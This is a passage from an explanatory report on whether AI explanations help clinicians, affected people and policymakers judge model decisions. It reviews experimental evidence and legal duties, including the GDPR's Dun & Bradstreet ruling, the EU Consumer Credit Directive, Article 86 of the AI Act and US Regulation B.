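The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy of 73% without any model. The heatmaps seemed to reduce the accuracy lost to the biased models by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even with heatmaps, clinicians were much less accurate with the biased models than alone.

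This is discouraging because the mistakes were visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. To use the heatmap, a clinician had to know what the highlighting meant, notice that the bones were irrelevant to pneumonia, and reject the prediction. A sentence such as "This prediction depends mainly on the patient's age" would probably have been easier to act on, though the study did not test this.

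### What the reviews find

In the most recent meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. They call this moderate in the abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use in the paper. A correlation of this size means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. Results varied between studies much more than chance would explain. Two thirds of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about whether people's trust was deserved.

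The review by Raees and Papangelis is more useful for that question because it includes only experiments with objective measures of over-reliance, under-reliance or appropriate reliance. The researchers tested explanations and other ways of helping people use advice well. These interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. This count doesn't account for the size and quality of the studies, but it gives no reason to expect that adding explanations will usually help.

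When explanations help, the benefit can be small. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in ordinary language improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations did not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice, so the gain probably came from people accepting more of the right advice. This is better than accepting all advice more readily, but the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

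### Is it better to explain the case or the whole model?

Whole-model explanations might help people recognise a mistake by showing them what the model normally does. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, examined this using data from two earlier experiments, in which 242 people recruited online reviewed loan or job applications. Participants saw a model's prediction, its confidence, and either each feature's contribution to that prediction or what the paper calls a "model-centric" explanation.

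When the model was right, people who saw the contributions had 46% higher odds of deciding correctly, or about 6% more accuracy by the paper's estimate. High stated confidence from the model had a larger effect, nearly tripling the odds of a correct decision.

When the model was wrong and had low confidence, the effect depended on how much people enjoy thinking hard, a trait called *need for cognition*. Among people with little of it, the share who copied the model's mistake was about 28% with a model-centric explanation and 11% with feature contributions. Among people with a lot of it, the shares were 17% and 24%. Perhaps the more analytical participants used the contributions to build a case for the wrong answer. But this result comes from only 133 decisions, and the paper's regression coefficients imply much higher rates of copying for the job applications. The direction of the effect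 is more believable than its size, but a second study is needed to confirm even the direction.

The comparison has a more basic problem, which is that the "model-centric" explanations in the loan experiment were anchors, which explain single predictions. Only the job experiment, with 96 of the 242 participants, compared an explanation of one case with an explanation of the whole model. The combined results may therefore reflect the difference between numbers and rules as much as the difference in scope.

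*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) used a tool that recommends computer science papers to make a cleaner comparison. The single-prediction explanation listed two to four terms that led the tool to recommend a particular paper. The whole-model explanation listed the 80 terms that mattered most to the user's recommendations in general, and users could adjust each term's importance. The researchers ran an exploratory study and then a controlled one, each with 30 computer scientists.

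People who had explanations of both the whole model and its individual recommendations could better explain how the recommendations should improve than people who had only one kind. But the whole-model explanation worked better alone for quickly finding irrelevant recommendations and papers that the tool had missed. A missed paper has no explanation of its own, so a user can only find out why it is missing by looking at how the model works in general. Similarly, a doctor who reads only the explanations of positive recommendations will not learn which patients the model misses.

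This evidence is tentative because none of the differences in the exploratory study remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They also note that the results could differ where the stakes are higher or the system is harder to understand. They describe an earlier study of re-arrest predictions in which explanations of single predictions helped people judge whether the model was fair in particular cases, while participants considered whole-model explanations more useful for understanding the model.

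### Overgeneralising from one explanation

A professional who has read a few explanations will form a picture of the model, and that picture may be wrong. Xuan and colleagues found that people overgeneralise from explanations that are easy to understand. For example, a doctor who takes Ana's account as a description of the whole drug model will suspect a mistake when the model recommends the drug to a type II patient with a low marker A, even though the model has followed its usual rules.

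A more confusing explanation might have left the doctor aware that she didn't understand the model. People can therefore report better understanding when they have acquired a false belief. Ratings like those in the study by Brown and colleagues can't distinguish understanding from false belief, but asking people to predict the model's output for new cases can. Ribeiro and colleagues tested their students this way, and those who had seen one LIME explanation often made a wrong prediction even though they could have answered that they didn't know.

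An explanation can discourage overgeneralising by stating how far it applies. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactuals that give a single value with ones that give a range. For instance, telling an applicant that any income from $40,000 to $60,000 would lead to approval reveals more about the model than giving $45,000 as an example. Compared with no explanation, only the ranges significantly increased how often people relied on the system, and only when participants could see all the information about the case. When the experimenters hid important features, people relied on the system in most scenarios whether or not they had an explanation. People may rely on a system more even when it is wrong, so it remains to be shown that ranges also help them notice mistakes.

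### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Subjects often have less chance than professionals to check a decision, and more to lose from it. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and the third received no explanation.

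On a seven-point scale, *cognitive trust*, meaning confidence that the process was reliable, was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. *Affective trust*, or emotional confidence in the process, was 2.72 without one and 3.60 with one. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who had read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who had read how it reached its recommendation.

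These are large changes for a few sentences of text, but the experiment, as described, does not show that the trust was deserved. It varied the explanation without varying whether the ruling was correct, so trust would have increased by the same amount if every imagined ruling had been wrong.

This is more worrying because a description of how the AI works reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation itself (0.93 points). The description is the same for everybody, so it can't show someone whether the court has made a mistake in their case. A good description of a reliable process is some reason to expect a sound ruling, but people who can't tell whether a process is reliable might be just as reassured by a description of an unreliable one.

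According to the researchers, explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. If this is right, the explanations worked partly as a courtesy. Courtesy has value, and people who lose a case deserve to know how it was decided. But a court can be equally courteous about a bad decision, so its courtesy may not be evidence that the ruling is sound.

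Whether a fall in appeals is good depends on which appeals disappear. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and half of the people concerned appeal, 50 against wrong rulings and 450 against sound ones. If an explanation discourages a fifth of all appeals, regardless of merit, it spares 90 people the cost and delay of a hopeless appeal but leaves 10 more with a wrong ruling that they might have overturned. An explanation that helped people recognise mistakes could lead to more appeals against wrong rulings and even fewer against sound ones, for example 80 and 270. The total falls in both cases, so a court that counted only the total could not tell them apart.

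*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons for letting people contest a ruling: it corrects errors, and it respects the dignity of the people involved. An explanation that persuades someone to drop a justified appeal leaves the error uncorrected, even if the explanation feels respectful.

To find out whether such trust is deserved, an experiment should vary the quality of the decision or of the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the reasons a model gave for insulin doses, so that each feature appeared with the wrong contribution, and showed these explanations to doctors without telling them they were faulty. In a court experiment, if a faulty explanation reduced appeals as much as a correct one, people would be responding to something other than the explanation's content.

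Loan applicants may be just as easy to reassure. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), average trust in a simulated loan system was 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation and 4.22 when people could question the system. Participants were also more accepting of a deliberately flawed model that was about 65% accurate if they could follow its reasoning or challenge it. But the study had just 15 participants, divided among four types of explanation, so its results only justify running a larger one.

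Too little trust is also harmful. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust in AI*, Alam and Mueller (2021) point out that patients may ignore or reject a correct diagnosis if nobody explains it. If Ana refused a helpful drug because a computer had recommended it, an explanation that included the trial results could give her a good reason to take it.

### When do better explanations lead to better decisions?

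The quality of an explanation most clearly affects people's ratings. In one experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts, altered images showing what would have changed the prediction scored higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction than two kinds of highlighting. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* considers this experiment the most rigorous in its review. The effect on actual understanding is less certain, because an explanation can seem clear and still lead people to wrong conclusions about other cases. The effect on decisions is usually small, and some explanations make decisions worse.

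The exceptions suggest that an explanation needs to give people information they have not already seen. Radensky and colleagues describe a question-answering experiment in which explanations of this kind did help people judge when the system was right. Most explanations only show how much weight the model gave to facts already on the screen. A doctor who has read a patient's blood results learns little about whether a diagnosis is right from a chart of how much each result contributed to it, but a passage she had overlooked in the medical record could give her good reason to change her mind.

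An explanation may also help by making people reconsider their own answer, even when the prediction it supports is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports with the help of a model. On some tasks where both the people and the model had been wrong, the explanation of the model's wrong answer led people to the right one.

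*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that people tend to treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. It proposes making them check the advice, for instance by having them say why it might be wrong before they can accept it. This is plausible, but it takes time, and people may not like it. The paper cites an experiment in which, when the model was wrong, people performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose the type of explanation its doctors preferred could therefore pick the one that lets the most mistakes through. It would learn more by giving the doctors invented cases with known errors and counting how many they catch.

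## What do policymakers need from explanations, and what does the law require?

Policymakers have to decide whether a hospital should use a model at all before any doctor can catch its mistakes. To decide, they need to know how often the model is wrong, whether its errors affect some groups more than others, and whether it does better than current practice. They can't learn this from an explanation of one person's case.

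Suppose a health authority is considering a model that selects patients for a scan. Doctors currently choose 2,000 patients out of every 10,000. The model would choose the same number, and a trial that followed up every patient gives these results:

| Patients | Have the disease | Doctors find | Model finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| City clinics | 800 | 560 (70%) | 700 (87.5%) |
| Rural clinics | 200 | 140 (70%) | 100 (50%) |
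| All | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 800 (80%) |

Outcome counts show that the model finds 100 more cases overall but 40 fewer among rural patients. Without those counts, the authority would not know about this trade-off. It could accept the trade-off, leave the choice to doctors in rural clinics, or ask the developers to improve the model first.

Suppose every patient also gets a faithful explanation. A rural patient with the disease learns that her score was low because she has rarely been to hospital. The explanation doesn't show that she is ill, that the model misses half of the rural patients who have the disease, or that a doctor would have been more likely to find hers. All 10,000 explanations together wouldn't show these things either, because they describe how the model reached its scores and not what happened to the patients.

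### What single cases can add

Once the authority knows that the model misses rural patients, explanations can help find the cause. If rare hospital visits lowered the scores of most of the missed patients, the model may be treating distance from a hospital as a sign of good health. The developers could replace the hospital-visit feature and measure the results again.

An explanation can also reveal that a decision was made on improper grounds, and a single case may be enough to justify an objection. If a counterfactual shows that a lender's model would have approved a rejected applicant had their religion been different, an official can object without knowing the model's error rate.

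However, a lack of such cases proves little. If an improper ground affects a share $q$ of decisions, and an official reads $n$ explanations chosen at random, the probability that none of them reveals it is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 1\%$ and $n = 100$, the chance of missing the problem is 37%. The official would need to read 299 explanations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, assuming that the explanations always mention religion when it affects the decision. It is better to change the recorded religion in every file, run the model again and calculate the share of decisions that change. This takes a computer moments, but it misses the effect of other information in the files that stands in for religion.

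### Do explanations improve officials' trust?

The experiments in the previous section didn't test the officials who authorise systems. Amarasinghe and colleagues draw on long experience with public bodies to describe what policymakers need, but they didn't measure whether explanations make policymakers' trust better founded.

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested two kinds of transparency on citizens: making an algorithm accessible for inspection, and explaining its decision. Explanations had the larger effect on trust, but the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Officials can use such results to gauge how the public may react to a system, but not to judge whether the system deserves approval.

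A direct test would give officials the files on several systems, some of which work badly, and measure whether explanations help them reject the bad ones. Explanations could easily make officials more likely to accept a bad system. If a vendor presents five convincing cases, they show only that the model can be right five times, but an official may remember them better than a table of error rates. Until somebody runs such a test, it seems safer to give officials the outcome figures first and use individual cases to investigate those figures.

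### Laws about decisions and laws about systems

Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, find a similar division in European law. A rejected loan applicant needs an explanation of that decision, while questions about a product's safety require an explanation of the whole model. They conclude that each area of law needs explanations with different properties, and that current methods don't fully meet the needs of any area. The main shortcomings are that explanations may not match the model and lack good estimates of their reliability.

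Some legal duties involve both kinds of evidence. A company director who follows a model's recommendation remains solely responsible for the decision, and may have to compensate the company if the decision was careless. Fresz and colleagues report that legal scholars disagree about whether directors may rely on a black box. Many see no problem if the company monitors the model properly and its results are correct, which is evidence about the system. Others argue that a director who can't explain a decision has made an unfounded one, however good the model's record is.

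Several laws give people a right to reasons for a single decision:

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved | 2018 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | An explanation, a chance to respond and a review | 20 November 2026 |
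| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on a literal reading, but see below |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusals of credit and similar decisions | The specific principal reasons | Already in force |

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

For years, scholars disputed whether the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, contained a right to an explanation, which it mentions explicitly only in its preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in 2025, ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it does.

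The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. An automated assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company objected that the logic was a trade secret.

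In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the law. The company had told CK little more than her score and that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The City of Vienna then declined to enforce the judgment, so CK had to sue again. The court that heard this second case noticed that the information the company had given CK suggested her credit standing was very good, although the operator had refused her because it was supposedly poor. In 2022 this court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

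The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person couldn't follow them. A company can't avoid the duty by arguing that its system is too complicated. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court's press release about the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the company used them.

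The explanation is meant to let people give their view of a decision and contest it, so one that is easy to read but gives CK nothing to dispute would fall short. The words "actually applied" also affect the choice of method. A LIME explanation that fits the model badly describes a different procedure from the one that produced the score, so a company that relies on it may not have met its duty. However, the Court did not discuss particular methods.

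It did suggest that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, the kind Wachter and colleagues had proposed. For example, the company might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. She could then show that the recorded date was wrong, or argue that the length of her residence has nothing to do with paying a phone bill. But the company could also pick a true counterfactual that is easier to defend, and the ruling leaves national courts to judge whether a particular one is enough.

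### Who checks whether the explanation is true?

The contradiction in CK's file left open how she could tell whether a new explanation was accurate. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that the company disclose the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check for consistency.

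The Court of Justice did not make this list a minimum standard. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when access would endanger a trade secret.

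A company therefore can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling its model secret, but the person may never see the evidence that the explanation is true. This is a reasonable compromise if the authority tests the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg concluded that an auditor needs that kind of access to detect false explanations. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work, so they are better placed than CK to test a model, but they also need staff who can do it.

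The right covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing". A lender can't avoid it simply by buying a score from another company. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But if Ana's doctor considers the model's advice and then decides for herself, Ana probably has no right to an explanation under this part of the GDPR.

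### New rules for consumer credit

The new Consumer Credit Directive covers more decisions than the GDPR in one respect. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, a borrower has rights whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The borrower can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also respond and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

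The lender must tell rejected applicants that it used automated processing, that they have a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision. This matters because people who don't know that a model assessed them are unlikely to ask how it worked. If the lender rejected them because of a credit database search, it must also tell them the search result, which database it consulted and which categories of data it considered. These details may be more useful than an explanation of the model to somebody like Aisha, whose bank overstated her debts.

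The directive also protects borrowers who never read an explanation. It bars lenders from using sensitive data, such as health or religion, or information from social networks in their assessments. Lenders must also document their assessment procedures, so a regulator can inspect the records even if nobody complains.

EU countries have to apply the rules from 20 November 2026, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Because the rules are in a directive, each country has to put them into national law, and some details may differ. National courts will also have to decide what counts as a clear explanation. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling is an obvious guide, although it interprets a different law.

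### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before SHAP existed. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must state the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be an acceptable reason.

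The official commentary on the regulation describes two ways to select reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The largest shortfalls become the reasons. The choice can change the answer, as in this invented example:

| | Income | Time in current job |
|---|---|---|
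| Applicant's points | 20 | 30 |
| Average, all applicants | 35 | 40 |
| Average, applicants who just passed | 25 | 42 |

Compared with all applicants, this person falls short by 15 points for income and 10 for time in the job, so income is the main reason. Compared with those who barely passed, the shortfalls are 5 and 12, so time in the job is the main reason. Both explanations are true, and the commentary permits either method. For a system that adds up points, the shortfalls against all applicants are the SHAP values (with marginal averaging and the signs reversed). The comparison with people who barely passed is probably more useful to somebody who wants to qualify next time.

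### The right in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *Déjà vu?* (2025) contrasts this with the GDPR, which requires information about the logic of an automated decision. Under the AI Act, a rejected job applicant could therefore ask how the recruiter used a model's score, as well as how important the score was. This partly fills the gap that Huang and Grote leave by assuming that the model decides alone.

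The right applies to decisions that rely on most of the systems in Annex III of the Act, a list that includes tools for hiring and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Software that qualifies as a medical device normally falls under a different part of the Act, so Ana probably couldn't use Article 86 either. The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may add little for many consumer loans.

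The start date of the right in Article 86 is not entirely clear. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, specifies that the postponement concerns sections 1 to 3 of chapter III. Article 86 is in chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August 2026.

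One argument for the later date is that the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk are in section 1 of chapter III. Until those rules apply, a company could say it has no high-risk system to explain. Another law firm's guide, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, warns readers not to assume every deadline has moved. A company that wants to be safe should be ready to explain such decisions now.

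### Duties that concern the whole system

Other parts of the AI Act come closer to what policymakers need. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and must state how accurate a system is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. For the scanning model, this could reveal the difference between city and rural patients before an authority buys it. These duties are among those postponed to December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Fresz and colleagues add that the Act is vague about how transparent a system has to be.

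Australia has chosen general disclosure. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty covers decisions that could significantly affect a person's rights or interests, if a computer program uses personal information to make them or does something substantially and directly related to making them. The policy must state the kinds of personal information the programs use and the kinds of decisions involved.

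Everybody can read the same policy, so journalists and regulators can learn from it that a system exists. It doesn't explain why a decision went against a particular person. The duty doesn't require error rates either, so an official who wanted to know whether the program works would have to ask for more.

Under US law, software that advises health professionals can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, and so face lighter regulation, if it meets several conditions. One is that it must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify. Software that fails the conditions can still reach hospitals as a regulated device, so the law doesn't generally require that doctors be able to review every recommendation.

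The drug model could plausibly meet the review condition, since a doctor can check its rules against the patient's results. If the model were a black box, a chart of SHAP values would be a weak substitute for those rules. The chart shows which features raised the score, but a doctor also needs medical evidence to judge whether those features should have raised it.

### What legal experts thought of the explanations

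Few studies have asked lawyers whether the usual explanation methods satisfy the law. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) approached about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions, received nine completed questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts played the part of a legal adviser to a bank that had refused a loan. The bank's model was a random forest with about 82% accuracy.

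Every expert saw a global SHAP plot, which ranks the features that matter most across all applicants. Each also saw two of three explanations of the single decision:

- a local SHAP plot
- altered versions of the applicant that would have got the loan, from a counterfactual method called DiCE
- a rule that led to the refusal and another that would have led to approval, from a method called LORE

The experts thought the global plot would not help the applicant. It contained nothing about the applicant's own case, and they thought an average customer would struggle to understand it. One suspected it was misleading, because it seemed to suggest that moving money from savings to a checking account would improve the chance of getting a loan. Another found it impossible to "build up a coherent argument solely on this explanation". A bank that sends every refused customer the same plot has probably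 not explained its decision.

The explanations of the single decision did better, but not well. In a small majority of responses about DiCE, experts considered it suitable for contesting the refusal, and one said customers could use it to check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. But in most responses they thought it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One commented that it "seems great to make a customer happy" but didn't help to assess the risk of discrimination.

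Experts were evenly divided on whether the local SHAP plot would help a customer contest the decision. Some found it confusing, although one remarked that customers would at least know where to inquire further. Only four experts saw LORE, and their views ranged from "hardly helpful" to clearer than the other methods. Several wanted plain text instead of plots, or alongside them. In the interviews, some favoured combining an explanation of the model with an explanation of the decision.

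These results fit the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling fairly well. A counterfactual can give somebody a reason to object, as the Court suggested, while leaving them unable to tell whether the bank treated them fairly. But nine experts are too few to show what lawyers in general think, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. They also asked the lawyers what customers would understand instead of testing customers directly.

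Each expert saw one correct refusal and one mistaken refusal, in which the applicant was in fact a good risk. Their judgements of the explanations hardly differed between the two. This is reasonable if they were judging whether the explanations met a legal standard, since a person has the same right to reasons in either case. But the study therefore provides no evidence that the explanations would help someone recognise a mistaken refusal.

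State and colleagues assumed that the bank explained its model truthfully. In the questionnaire, the experts saw no conflict of interest between bank and customer, but in the interviews one expert saw "conflicts in many dimensions". That expert's view seems more realistic, for the reasons Bordt and colleagues gave.

### Does a right to an explanation protect anyone?

*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) argues that explanation rights are reassuring but misleading. A legal explanation is supposed to identify what caused a decision and show that it was justified. Most machine learning models find statistical patterns, which do neither. If CK learned that two more years at her address would have changed her score, she would know something true about the model, but not whether living longer at one address makes people pay their bills, or why a phone company should be allowed to judge her by it.

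On this view, better counterfactuals won't solve the problem because they don't provide a justification. The paper proposes a four-part test for whether an explanation is legally adequate, and the test ties transparency to justification. The paper accepts that explanations can help people audit a system, but considers them insufficient for holding anyone accountable.

Several findings support this criticism. Correct explanations can still be uninformative about the model, and in the court experiment they reduced people's intention to appeal although there was no evidence that the rulings were sound. A right to explanation could therefore make people less likely to challenge a bad decision, even when the explanation is polite and accurate. Relying on individuals to enforce the right also favours people with time and money. CK's dispute had reached a court by 2019, and in 2025 judges were still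 deciding what the company had to tell her about a contract worth €10 a month.

Defenders can reply that people need to know the grounds of a decision before they can demand a justification for them. CK can't object to the use of her address if nobody tells her that it mattered. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly, holding that people who can't understand the reasons for a decision can't make full use of their right to contest it. The right to an explanation can also expose problems. CK's insistence on one revealed that the company's account of her credit standing didn't match the refusal, and the Court held that the company had to explain how it had reached the result that counted against her.

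*Déjà vu?* defends the AI Act's right to an explanation as complementary protection, despite its similarity to the GDPR's. In *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, Metikoš and Ausloos (2025) examine cases from courts and data protection authorities across the EU. They find that the right has raised questions about its scope, its content and how to balance it against other interests. They expect many of the same questions under the AI Act and think the existing cases can help answer them. This suggests that the right is still developing, which is a fair reply to the criticism that it is empty, but is of little help to people who need a loan now.

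An explanation doesn't justify a decision, as critics point out, but this is a reason to add other protections, not to abolish the right to an explanation. The Consumer Credit Directive combines an explanation with human review and limits on the data that lenders may use. An explanation is a modest help if the borrower has to show that a ground for the decision is improper, but it helps much more if the lender has to defend the ground once the borrower has identified it.

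Individual complaints also can't replace testing the system. Suppose a scoring error leads a company to wrongly refuse 1,000 people, and ten of them complain. Correcting only those ten cases leaves 990 wrongful refusals in place. A data protection authority that receives the ten complaints can demand access to the model, find the error and require the company to reconsider all 1,000 cases.
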